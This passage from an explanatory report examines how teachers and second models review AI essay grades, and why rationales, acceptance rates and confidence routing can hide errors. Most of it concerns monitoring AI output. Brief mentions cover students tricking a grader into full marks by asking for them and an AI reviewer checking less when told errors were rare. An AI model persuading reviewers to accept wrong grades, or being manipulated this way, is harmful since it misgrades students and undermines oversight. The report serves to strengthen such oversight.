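| Highlighted path added | Small or medium | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added | Large | Fell |
| Written directions added ("left, up, right...") | Any | No clear change |
| Highlighted path in place of written directions | Medium or large | Fell |
| Path turned blue after crossing a wall | Large | Fell to 0% |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | Large | Fell |

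A highlighted path saved little effort in the small mazes, because they were easy to solve directly, but it saved a great deal in the large ones. The written directions contained the same information, but people had to trace each word on the maze. People given these directions accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. The result for the blue path comes from only 15 people.

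In the last study, participants were willing to give up credits for an explanation that saved them effort. They could do a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion, or for fewer credits with an explanation as well. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones.

A 60-word rationale resembles the written directions more than the highlighted path, because the teacher has to find the part of the essay that each sentence is about. If the account carries over to grading, few teachers will use such rationales to check scores, and teachers will check more carefully when a mistake matters more, as in a final exam. Highlighting the relevant sentence in the essay should help more than a rationale, especially in a long essay. Explanations should help little with one-line answers,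 because marking the answer takes no longer than reading the explanation.

It is uncertain how well the account carries over to grading. Every wrong answer in the experiments had a fault, the broken wall, that anyone who followed the path could see, but a wrong grade can come with a rationale in which every statement is true. Vasconcelos and colleagues also caution that they did not test tasks without a single correct answer, which would include much essay marking.

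### High acceptance rates

Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, studied how 117 teachers used 1,349 comments that a model had drafted for real students, mostly in Brazil. The teachers sent 1,050 (77.8%) unchanged. The drafts they edited contained more explanation of the subject and were longer, averaging 48 words compared with 42 for the others. The teachers cut them to an average of 41. Teachers evidently notice length when they edit, but these comments were written for students, not as explanations for the teachers themselves.

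Teachers differed greatly in how often they edited drafts. The paper reports that 57 of the 117 never edited one, while the most active tenth changed about two-thirds of theirs. Some of those 57 may have had few drafts to edit, because the number per teacher varied widely around an average of 11.5.

On this platform, the teacher first marked the answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the model then wrote a comment to match. A teacher who sent the comment unchanged was mostly accepting the model's wording of her own verdict, so the 77.8% does not show approval of AI grades. Borchers and colleagues add that teachers may leave a draft alone because they are short of time or find editing a nuisance.

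FeedbackWriter is closer to automated grading. It was developed from the economics tool that five teaching assistants had found rigid, and still uses GPT-4o to produce highlights, verdicts and suggested comments. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Each assistant used FeedbackWriter for one of two assignments and a version without AI suggestions for the other. When using FeedbackWriter, they left 88.7% of the model's verdicts unchanged.

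Michigan Engineering's news report, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, says the assistants "agreed with" about 88% of the verdicts, but the software recorded only that they had not changed those verdicts. An invented example shows why the difference matters. Two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer's method | Wrong verdicts changed | Right verdicts changed | Left unchanged | Wrong after review |
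|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every verdict against the essay | 90 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 89% | 30 |
| Changes a verdict when its rationale sounds weak | 11 of 100 | 99 of 900 | 89% | 188 |

Both reviewers accept 89% of the verdicts. The careful one removes most of the errors. The other never opens the essays and rejects verdicts whose rationales sound weak. Weak-sounding rationales are no more common among wrong verdicts than right ones, so she almost doubles the number of errors. A school can't tell the two reviewers apart by their acceptance rate, so it needs some grades it already knows are wrong, such as planted errors.

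An unchanged verdict need not mean either agreement or inattention. The reviewer may simply be following Ofqual's rule and leaving a reasonable mark alone.

### What the assistants probably missed

A second result in Lu and colleagues' paper helps to interpret the 88.7%. A human expert spent more than 13 hours judging 60 essays on 35 rubric points each, and disagreed with GPT-4o on 15.4% of the verdicts, or about 5.4 per essay. The assistants changed fewer verdicts per essay. The paper reports 2,747 changes, or 3.9 per essay, but its averages per essay add up to only about 1,990, or 2.8 per essay.

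By either count, the assistants left many verdicts unchanged that the expert would have changed. Some of these were probably reasonable differences of opinion, and the expert's 60 essays may not have been ones that assistants had graded with FeedbackWriter. But the gap is large enough that the acceptance rate is a poor estimate of how often the model was right.

Assistants also changed far fewer verdicts in the second assignment, an average of 0.67 per first draft, down from 4.74 in the first. Lu and colleagues credit a clearer rubric, which they believe made the model more accurate. They may be right, but the groups had swapped, so different assistants used FeedbackWriter the second time, and they may have checked less.

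The model's accuracy alone is unlikely to explain how many verdicts the assistants changed. The expert checked 30 essays from each assignment and disagreed with the model on an average of 5.4 verdicts per essay. If the model made only 0.67 mistakes per essay in the second assignment, it must have made about ten per essay in the first, more than twice as many as the assistants changed. So in at least one assignment, the assistants left many verdicts that the expert thought were wrong. Separate accuracy figures for the two assignments would show which one.

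Across 703 essays, the assistants moved the model's highlights only 11 times, but this doesn't show that the highlights were nearly perfect. In interviews, the assistants said they used the highlights to find the right part of the essay and saw no point in correcting them afterwards. They did correct verdicts, because those affected the student's score.

The assistants' own accounts are more reassuring than the numbers. All of them said they kept in mind that the model could be wrong and made their own judgement before looking at its verdict. Several said they went back to the essay when they disagreed with the model and sometimes found a mistake they had missed. One preferred a strict grader because, if the model wrongly said that a student had met a requirement, she might skip over it. A wrongly awarded mark is easier to miss than a wrongly withheld one because the requirement seems to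 have been dealt with already.

However, people can misjudge how long their own work takes. Some assistants said that FeedbackWriter saved them time, and one called grading with it much quicker, but according to the logs they took about as long with it as without it. They produced more feedback in that time, averaging 286 words per essay instead of 157. The assistants in Leuven may also have misjudged the time when they predicted that reading the explanations would take extra time, since they never marked a full set of essays with them.

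Students who received comments written with FeedbackWriter improved their essays by about five percentage points more than the others did. An automated scorer that followed the same steps as FeedbackWriter measured this difference, and Lu and colleagues cite the 88.7% as one reason to trust the scorer. That reason is weak if assistants left some wrong verdicts unexamined. The two groups did about equally well on a later test, marked by people who didn't know which comments each student had received.

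### Longer answers, higher confidence

Reviewers may ignore the grader's explanation, but if they do read it, its length can affect their judgement.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to have answered a question correctly. The questions came from academic tests and trivia quizzes. In the experiment on length, 179 participants saw long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words), or about nine words that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The researchers also varied the stated certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure".

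Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident again when the explanations were long. But they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the extra confidence was not justified. The study measured this by the chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, a difference too small to show that length made people worse.

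The models had information that could have helped people judge their answers, but their explanations left most of it out. In another experiment, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6 on the same measure, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves. When they rejected a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, the answer they chose instead was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. A biology teacher knows far more about the plant in the dark than they knew about their questions, but she can use that knowledge only if she reads what the student wrote. If she reads only the grader's rationale, she is in much the same position as the participants, judging a text by how convincing it sounds.

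### Confidence without the right content

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models rather than people as readers. It asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to estimate how far off forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use were. Some versions included an account of the factors behind the forecast, up to 200 words long and written by one of the same two models.

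The models' self-rated confidence in their wrong estimates was 3.46 out of 5 with only the basic data and 3.90 with all the available information, including the written account. Most of the increase probably came from the statistics shown alongside the account. Across all estimates, right and wrong, confidence was 3.81 with the statistics alone and 3.92 with the account added, a difference that was not statistically significant.

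A second experiment compared no account, the correct account and an account written for a different week. Confidence averaged 3.81 with no account, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the mismatched one, so the mismatched account raised confidence almost as much as the correct one. The correct account's effect was statistically significant, unlike in the first experiment. Because the two experiments made nearly the same comparison, the effect of prose on its own is uncertain. Accuracy stayed between 45% and 48% in all three conditions.

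Written accounts did the clearest harm when the researchers corrupted the data behind the forecasts. The models identified 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without an account, but only 15% with one. The accounts described the corrupted figures accurately and in a sensible tone, which made the forecasts look normal.

Something similar could happen in an exam if a scanner loses the second page of an essay. The grader might write a fluent rationale about the missing conclusion, with no hint that the student had written one. We don't know whether teachers would be fooled as often as the two models were. The experiment applies more directly to a developer who uses one language model to review another's grades.

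### Wordy explanations of wrong grades

Language models tend to write more than they need to. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) developed a rubric for explanations and applied it to texts by people and six language models. One of their four tasks was to place English learners' essays at one of three levels and explain the choice. Two human experts and GPT-4o rated a sample of 920 explanations across the four tasks.

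The raters judged few explanations bad. The models' bad explanations were usually too wordy, and rarely had poor grammar or word choice. People's bad explanations were more often incoherent. The rubric may exaggerate the models' wordiness relative to more serious faults, because raters first check whether an explanation is well written and concise, and check whether its evidence is plausible only if it passes. They therefore record a wordy explanation with bad evidence only as wordy.

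A well-rated explanation also did not guarantee a correct grade. Most explanations met the standard for good writing, yet on the larger set of essays from which the sample came, the models chose the right level only 48% of the time, and people 55%. The raters found more persuasive language in explanations of essay levels than in those for the other tasks, which Galvan-Sosa and colleagues link to the subjectivity of essay scoring. If other graders show the same pattern, teachers will see the most persuasive language in explanations they have the fewest facts to check against.

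A developer who rates rationales for quality could therefore fix the wordiness and still have a grader that explains wrong scores well.

### Telling ignored text from misleading text

An unread rationale wastes space and may give a school the false impression that its reviewers are checking the grades. A rationale that persuades a teacher to accept a wrong grade leaves the student worse off than if the teacher had seen only the score. Designers need to know which problem they have, because shortening the text helps mainly with the first. In the earlier example, "The student never names carbon dioxide" was true and takes two seconds to read, but it supported a wrong grade because the marking guidelines accepted "gas".

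One way to test whether reviewers read a rationale, and how it affects their judgement, is to give some reviewers the grade with a rationale and others the grade alone, then compare how often they accept wrong grades. If the rates are equal, reviewers may not have read the rationale. The written maze directions produced this result. If the group with rationales accepts more wrong grades, the text is misleading people, as explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment with factual questions. Rates can also be equal because the rationale helps some reviewers and misleads others while the rest ignore it, so it helps to look at individual reviewers as well as the average.

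There is little direct evidence that teachers skip rationales. One assistant in Leuven said she could accept some scores almost blindly, and one who used FeedbackWriter feared she might skip over a wrongly awarded mark. The two larger studies logged what teachers changed but not what they read. The maze experiments show that people often fail to use an explanation that is tedious to follow, but a person can read the directions and still give up partway through following them.

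Timing could provide better evidence of whether reviewers read the rationales, with little effort. Six rationales of 60 words take about 90 seconds to read, so a teacher who confirms all six scores within 20 seconds of opening an essay has not read the rationales in full. A longer time is weaker evidence that she did, because she may have spent it reading the essay, which is often more useful.

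## Choosing what to show, in what order, and for which grades

A teacher with 1,200 verdicts to review can't give each one the same attention, so the designer of her screen decides where that attention goes. The designer can show or hide the automated grader's verdict, put it before or after the teacher's own, and list every rubric point or only the doubtful ones. Some of these choices depend on each other. For example, hiding the verdict makes the most sense for grades the automated grader probably got wrong.

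### Showing or hiding the verdict

An evidence-only display shows the reviewer relevant passages without the grader's verdict or argument. For the plant answer, the teacher would see the carbon dioxide point beside "goes off as gas" and decide for herself. Hiding the verdict keeps her from accepting a wrong one, but she also loses the help of correct verdicts and has to mark the answer herself instead of reviewing a mark. Nor can she apply Ofqual's rule, which lets a reasonable mark stand, to a mark she can't see.

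*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects with 80 online workers, who each judged 20 deliberately difficult claims. Some saw ten passages from Wikipedia. Others saw an explanation, including a verdict, from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
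|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation, 2.5 with the passages, and 2.7 with both. Those who saw both still did worse when the AI was wrong than those who saw only the passages.

These figures give a rough rule for when to hide a verdict. If the AI is right with probability *a*, people are right with probability 0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) when they see its explanation, and 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*) when they see only passages. The two are equal when *a* is about 0.70, so hiding the verdict gives better decisions only when the AI is less accurate than that. Each group had only 16 people, so the threshold could easily be 0.6 or 0.8, and people may also trust an AI differently once they learn how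 often it errs.

People using either display were less accurate than GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-3.5 judged about 78% of the claims correctly, compared with about 74% for people who saw its explanations and about 73% for those who saw passages. A reviewer who knows less than the grader can easily lower the overall accuracy.

### Google DeepMind's test of ten displays

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) tested evidence-only displays on just the cases where the AI was unsure. They collected 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written in reply to real users. Trained fact-checkers had already determined whether each sentence was accurate.

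The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence, threw out the runs with formatting errors, and took the majority verdict of the rest. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority.

Overall, the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. Individual online workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several workers on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote 71.3%. Using the workers' verdict for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

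The next round tested whether the AI could still help people on sentences where it did worse than them. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated low-confidence sentences. One group had no AI help. One saw the AI's search results, and another saw the results with the quotations it had selected. Six saw various combinations of its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and one saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table gives accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

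| What people saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives accuracy without help as 69.3%, but the text repeatedly gives 67.3%, the only one of the two that fits the breakdown.

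People shown only the quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped more on sentences the AI got right, but also led people to abandon correct judgements on those it got wrong. A verdict shown with only a confidence figure also caused over-reliance. The two opposing outputs may have failed because they contained twice as much text as any other display.

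The evidence for the quotations is not very strong. Their gain over no help had a p-value of 0.023, which is modest when nine displays are compared with the same baseline. Their overall lead over the display with reasoning and verdicts could also be due to chance. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with a bonus for accuracy, people with quotations scored 72.4% and people without help 68.9%, a difference that could again be due to chance. The bonus, which doubled the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% right, didn't reduce over-reliance on the verdicts, although a bonus had done so in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks.

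To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the team ran the quotations display again and let earlier participants return. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. A school relying on one teacher would probably see a smaller gain, because individual raters in this round were right only 75.1% of the time. With one rater per sentence, overall accuracy would have been about 89.8%. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice.

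A later round suggests that practice matters a lot. Raters without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, slightly more than the earlier group got right with quotations. Quotations no longer made a clear difference. The fullest display, which showed reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

### What carries over to rubric grading

The argument for hiding the AI's reasoning on low-confidence cases applies to grading as well as fact-checking. If an automated grader is right only 60% of the time on low-confidence essays, a persuasive explanation of its score will often support the wrong mark.

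The benefit of the quotations may not carry over as well. The web quotations gave raters facts they didn't have, while a teacher already has the student's essay. A quotation can still save her time finding a sentence, but in the fact-checking study every display made people slower, perhaps because they read the linked pages.

The passages a grader quotes can also reveal its verdicts. If it shows a passage for every mark it awards and a blank for every mark it withholds, the teacher can tell which marks were awarded. An evidence-only display needs to show the closest passage for every rubric point, whether or not that passage earns the mark. The safest way to do this is to have the model select the passages before it decides on any marks.

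Teachers are probably more like the practised raters than the new ones. If so, quotations may not make an experienced marker more accurate, and a full display of reasoning and confidence could make her less accurate. The same quotations might help a trainee. Nobody has tested the ten displays with teachers marking essays, so a school should try at least the evidence-only version and the full one with its own staff.

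### Letting the teacher mark first

A designer can also hold back the automated grader's verdict until the teacher has given her own. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found less over-reliance on the AI when people had to make an initial decision before seeing its advice.

If the teacher marks first, any disagreement with the grader shows her which rubric point to look at again. The school also gets a mark that the grader could not have influenced, which it can use to check the grader. This takes time, because the teacher marks every answer in full and then spends a little longer on the comparison. She may also defend a mark she has just given, even when the grader has detected something she missed.

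Having teachers judge an answer before they see the grader's verdict takes too long to do for every grade, but it suits the doubtful ones, which need careful marking anyway. It also works well with a display that shows only the evidence. The teacher sees the rubric point and the closest passage, chooses "met" or "not met", and only then sees the grader's verdict.

### Sending only the doubtful grades to a person

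Confidence routing sends a person only the grades the automated grader is unsure about. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) tested a version called SURE on a programming course at the University of Amsterdam. The data came from 46 students and 130 questions in five assignments, and each answer could earn from 0 to 1 mark, in steps of 0.25.

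A model graded each answer 20 times. The most common score became the grade, and the certainty was the share of runs that gave it:

certainty = (runs that gave the most common score) ÷ (all runs)

The researchers used the first assignment to choose a certainty threshold, and settled on 0.7 to balance missed errors against needless reviews. If 15 of the 20 runs gave an answer half a mark, the certainty was 0.75 and the grade stood, but if only 13 did, a person reviewed the answer.

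The test on the other four assignments used three small OpenAI models, separately and together. A follow-up ran GPT-5 and two other models seven times each. For each student, the researchers calculated the range of grades that the human graders' marks would have produced, and counted how often the automated grade fell inside it.

| Grader | In human range without review | In human range with routing | Marking time saved |
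|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, by assignment | 33–76% | 52–80% | 78–87% |
| Three small models together, by assignment | 26–56% | 85–91% | 26–58% |
| GPT-5, whole course | 78% | 87% | About 93% |
| GPT-5 and two weaker models, whole course | 24% | 96% | About 40% |

Without review, the three small models together scored one student 3.2 points below the human range on the Dutch ten-point scale. With routing to review, no student's score was more than 0.4 points outside that range.

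Routing by disagreement misses grades that are wrong in nearly every run. Korthals and colleagues found that wrong scores often had near-unanimous agreement. GPT-5 graded so consistently that few answers went to a person, whether its grades were right or wrong. Adding two weaker models made the combined grades much worse before review, but their disagreements sent more of GPT-5's confident errors to a person. People then had to do about 60% of the marking instead of 7%.

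The results overstate the benefit of routing in one respect, because no one re-marked the flagged answers. Instead, the researchers replaced the model's score for each one with a mark that one of four human graders had already given. The same graders' marks defined the target range, so the more answers a system flags, the more of its grades will fall inside that range. Those graders had never seen the model's score. A teacher who sees it first may accept some of the errors that the simulation counted as corrected, so the results support routing most directly when the teacher marks before seeing the model's score.

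The rubric's wording can also produce errors that routing misses, because a misleading rubric point can push every run towards the same mistake. In an earlier version of the course's rubric, students lost the mark if they didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero, and GPT-4o often penalised those who had put the idea in other words. With that wording, 45% of the scores on the question were wrong, compared with 14% with a looser wording, although different models graded the second round.

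A grader can also estimate its confidence in a single run. In *CHiLLER*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) have an open-weight model assign a probability to each possible grade, and they use the highest probability as the confidence. They tested this on a data mining exam at Stockholm University, counting a grade as a large error if it was at least two marks from the teacher's.

| Confidence needed to accept a grade | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them |
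|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 of 180 | 8 of 12 |
| 0.50 | 29 of 180 | 9 of 12 |
| 0.60 | 53 of 180 | 11 of 12 |

At 0.50, the setting they chose, the teacher would review 16% of the answers and see three-quarters of the large errors. The other three large errors and about 24 smaller ones would go out as confident grades. These missed errors make up more than half of all the grades that differed from the teacher's.

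The 16% also excludes the 796 answers, out of the exam's 976, that a teacher had already marked and the system learned from. Counting those and the 29 it sent back, the teacher would have marked about 85% of the exam. The saving would be larger if the same questions came up again, but Raikote and colleagues found that confidence settings from earlier years of the course made the grader overconfident on the new exam. An earlier paper by the same group, *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026), reports automating the grading of 35–65% of answers in three other collections, at a level the group considers comparable to an expert's.

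Students can also trick a grader into high confidence. When an answer simply asked for full marks, a version of the grader with too little training on the course awarded them with maximum confidence.

A school therefore has to set the threshold using recent answers that its own teachers have marked. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes earlier systems that set theirs this way, with a fixed limit on the number of scoring errors. The school should also have a teacher mark a random sample of the confident grades without seeing the verdicts. If none of 100 sampled grades is wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, so a small sample will reveal a common fault but not a rare one.

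Routing doubtful rubric points to a teacher works better than routing doubtful total scores. Certainty measured on the total misses cases where the grader's runs agree on the score but withhold marks for different points. Routing single points also saves work, because when only one point of a six-point rubric is in doubt, the teacher makes one judgement instead of six. She still needs the whole essay, since a sentence that earns the mark may be pages away from the passage the grader picked.

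### Asking a second model to read the explanations

If teachers don't have time to read the explanations, a developer might have a second model read them instead. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) give good reasons to be careful about this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They showed 14 models a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They then repeated the test with an added explanation that supported the answer.

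| What the judge saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Answer with a short justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Answer with step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |

On average, explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer. To separate this from a change in their ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. If *W* is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *R* the share of right answers it rejects, then

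ability to discriminate = z(*W*) − z(*R*)

leaning towards rejection = ½[z(*W*) + z(*R*)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. With the average rates in the table, a short justification moves the first measure only from 0.54 to 0.61, but lowers the second from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges had become more lenient without becoming much better at spotting errors. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could miss the change.

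Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect on the judges as plain justifications, while generic text that didn't support the particular answer had almost none. Even on easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna was misled on a separate set of pictures. Telling the judge to be conservative helped some models and not others. It raised the share of wrong answers rejected by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B and lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5 8B. These were questions about pictures, and the judges were poor at them even without explanations, so the size of the effect in essay grading is unknown. Essay grading is similar, though,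 in that the judge has to check a claim against the original material and may find it easier to rely on the explanation.

A second model is more useful if it grades the work before it receives any explanation. Software can compare the second model's verdict on each rubric point with the first grader's and send disagreements to the teacher. This won't catch every confident error, because models often make the same mistakes. A model can still check whether each explanation supports its verdict, since that doesn't require deciding whether the grade is right.

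### What to open on request and what to confirm

The fact-checking display in Jain and colleagues' study kept selected quotations visible and put the full search results behind a click. A similar split seems sensible for grading, although the study didn't test it. The rubric point and the passage should be visible because the reviewer needs them for almost every check. The rationale can go behind a click because she needs it only when she can't see why the grader's judgment differs from hers.

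If the rationale stays closed until the reviewer has chosen a verdict, it is less likely to influence her choice. Requiring a click to open it also lets the software record which rationales she opened. The risk is that she never opens them. This does little harm if they contain only argument, but a lot if they contain the one passage that would have changed her mind.

The simplest way for a teacher to confirm a grade is with one button. It is quick, but it lets her approve six verdicts after reading one. Confirming each point separately takes her through all of them, but that means 1,200 clicks, and she can click without reading, as with the tick box in the Leuven prototype. If the grader's verdict is hidden and she has to choose "met" or "not met", it is harder to answer without thinking because she has nothing to agree with. She could still guess, but the school could notice that from her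 marks on answers it had already checked. It makes sense to require these choices only on the doubtful points and a few random ones, and to use a single confirmation for the rest.

### One essay on the screen

Suppose a student has written 500 words on why a town should close its centre to cars. The rubric has six yes-or-no points, worth one mark each. The grader has marked the essay 20 times, and the school sends a point to the teacher if fewer than 16 runs agree on it. The school chose that threshold using essays its teachers had marked. Software has also picked, at random, one point on which at least 16 runs agreed, to be checked.

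| Rubric point | Most common verdict | What the teacher sees first | What she must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a position | Met, 20 of 20 | Verdict and quotation | Nothing separate |
| Supports a reason with evidence | Met, 20 of 20 (random check) | Closest passage only | Choose a verdict |
| Says who would bear the costs | Not met, 19 of 20 | Verdict and closest passage | Nothing separate |
| Presents an opposing argument | Met, 20 of 20 | Verdict and quotation | Nothing separate |
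| Answers the opposing argument | Met, 12 of 20 | Closest passage only | Choose a verdict |
| Reaches a conclusion that follows | Met, 18 of 20 | Verdict and last paragraph | Nothing separate |

The screen shows the whole essay on the left, with the passages highlighted, and the six rubric points on the right. It doesn't show the second column of the table. It also leaves out the total, because a score of 5 out of 6 would reveal the hidden verdicts. The random check looks the same as the doubtful point, so the teacher can't tell which of the two the grader scored with high confidence.

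For the doubtful point, she sees this passage: "Shopkeepers worry about losing customers, but the Saturday market is always packed and hardly anyone drives to it." She decides it answers the opposing argument and chooses "met". She also chooses "met" for the random check, where the student cites a survey of residents.

The grader's verdicts on these two points now appear, along with the total of 5. If she disagreed with either verdict, she could open the rationale and marking notes for that point, then keep or change her choice. She can open the same details for the other four points at any time.

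Before the reviewer confirms the grade, she looks at the mark the grader withheld. The closest passage reads, "People from the villages would have to pay for the bus." That says who would bear a cost, so she awards the mark and confirms a 6. Nineteen of the 20 runs had wrongly withheld this mark, and routing alone would not have caught the error. She caught it because the screen showed the closest passage for withheld marks as well as awarded ones.

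A busier teacher might have missed it. For a final exam, the school could require a choice on every withheld mark, which would add one decision for this essay and perhaps four for a weak one. In ordinary use, the teacher makes two choices and one confirmation per essay, or 600 actions for 200 essays. For one-sentence answers, the designer could leave out the highlighted passages and show the answer beside the rubric points.

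## Measuring whether explanations help reviewers catch wrong grades

The teacher who spotted the wrongly withheld mark was invented, and a real one might have missed it. To find out whether a display helps reviewers catch wrong grades, a school has to give real reviewers some grades it knows are wrong and count how many they correct. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* repeats the regulator's rule that AI can't be the sole means of deciding a student's mark. If reviewers accept whatever they see, the AI decides the marks in practice, even though a person has confirmed each one.

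### Choosing the wrong grades

The best errors for a trial are ones the grader really made. Two teachers can mark a few hundred old answers without seeing the automated grades, and the trial can use the grades that both of them think are wrong. This may not yield enough errors of every kind, so the school can plant others. The plant question could supply these:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
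| Mark awarded for the wrong idea | Carbon dioxide mark given for "Leaves take in carbon dioxide" |
| Paraphrase missed | Respiration mark withheld from "release energy from food" |
| Requirement added | Carbon dioxide mark withheld because the answer never mentions leaves |
| Exception ignored | "Gas" rejected although the guidelines accept it |
| Passage overlooked | Mark withheld because the grader missed a sentence on the next page |

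Errors of omission are easy to leave out of a test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. People may find omissions just as hard to catch, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

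Each planted wrong grade needs an explanation that supports it. If the school changes a 3 to a 2 and keeps the original explanation, reviewers may notice the contradiction, which would make the display seem better than it is. The school can ask the model to argue for the wrong grade, then have a teacher check that the new explanation reads like the grader's usual ones.

A test of whether reviewers catch wrong grades also needs errors in the grades rather than in the student's work. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes a test in which seven errors were planted in copies of a project. Only fabricated data changed the mark much, from 95% to an average of 14%, and one grader still gave that copy full marks. This kind of test can show which errors a grader misses, but not whether a reviewer would correct the grade.

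The share of grades that are wrong affects how likely people are to catch each error. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorting pictures of blood cells missed 51% of the cancerous ones when these made up a tenth of the pictures, and a smaller share when they were more common. A trial in which half the grades are wrong would probably make any display look better than it would in daily use. Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate may matter too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures when its instructions gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%. Both groups in a trial should therefore get the same share of errors and the same instructions.

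### Running the trial

Suppose a school has 16 teachers and 400 automated grades, of which 40 are wrong. It divides the grades into eight sets of 50, each with five wrong ones, and gives each set to two teachers. One of the two, chosen by coin toss, sees only the scores, and the other also sees explanations.

A third group could mark the same answers without any automated grade, to show which errors teachers make anyway and which come from over-reliance on the grader. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, included such a group. On questions the AI got wrong, this group made fewer mistakes than people who saw its suggestions. The study is also a reason to recruit the people who will use the display, because tutors and online workers performed differently. When participants saw only the AI's answer, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and online workers on 76%.

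The software should record each final grade, the time the teacher took, and which passages and rationales she opened. A change counts as a catch only if the new grade is right or within the question's marking tolerance. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) gives the example of an eight-mark question on which examiners may differ from the agreed mark by one. Planted errors must exceed this tolerance, because a reviewer would be right to leave a smaller difference uncorrected.

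Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested how 12 experts responded to planted errors in an AI's scores for teaching videos. The experts first scored every video themselves on ten criteria, from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's scores and rationales and rated how much they agreed with each. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points. They excluded eight as invalid and analysed the other 26.

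The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and with 10% of the AI's correct ones. They noticed 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. They noticed undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts can use the AI critically, but the experts missed more than half of the errors even though they had already scored the videos and the researchers had removed cases in which the right score was unclear.

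The experts rarely changed their own scores after seeing the AI's, even when they disagreed with the AI. Dong and colleagues describe this as recognising errors without revising. But an expert whose own score is sound should keep it when the AI's is wrong. Noticing an error helps only if the student's grade changes, so a school needs to record the grade the student would receive. Every expert also saw the same display, so we can't tell from this study whether the rationales helped.

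### Why ratings and agreement are poor outcomes

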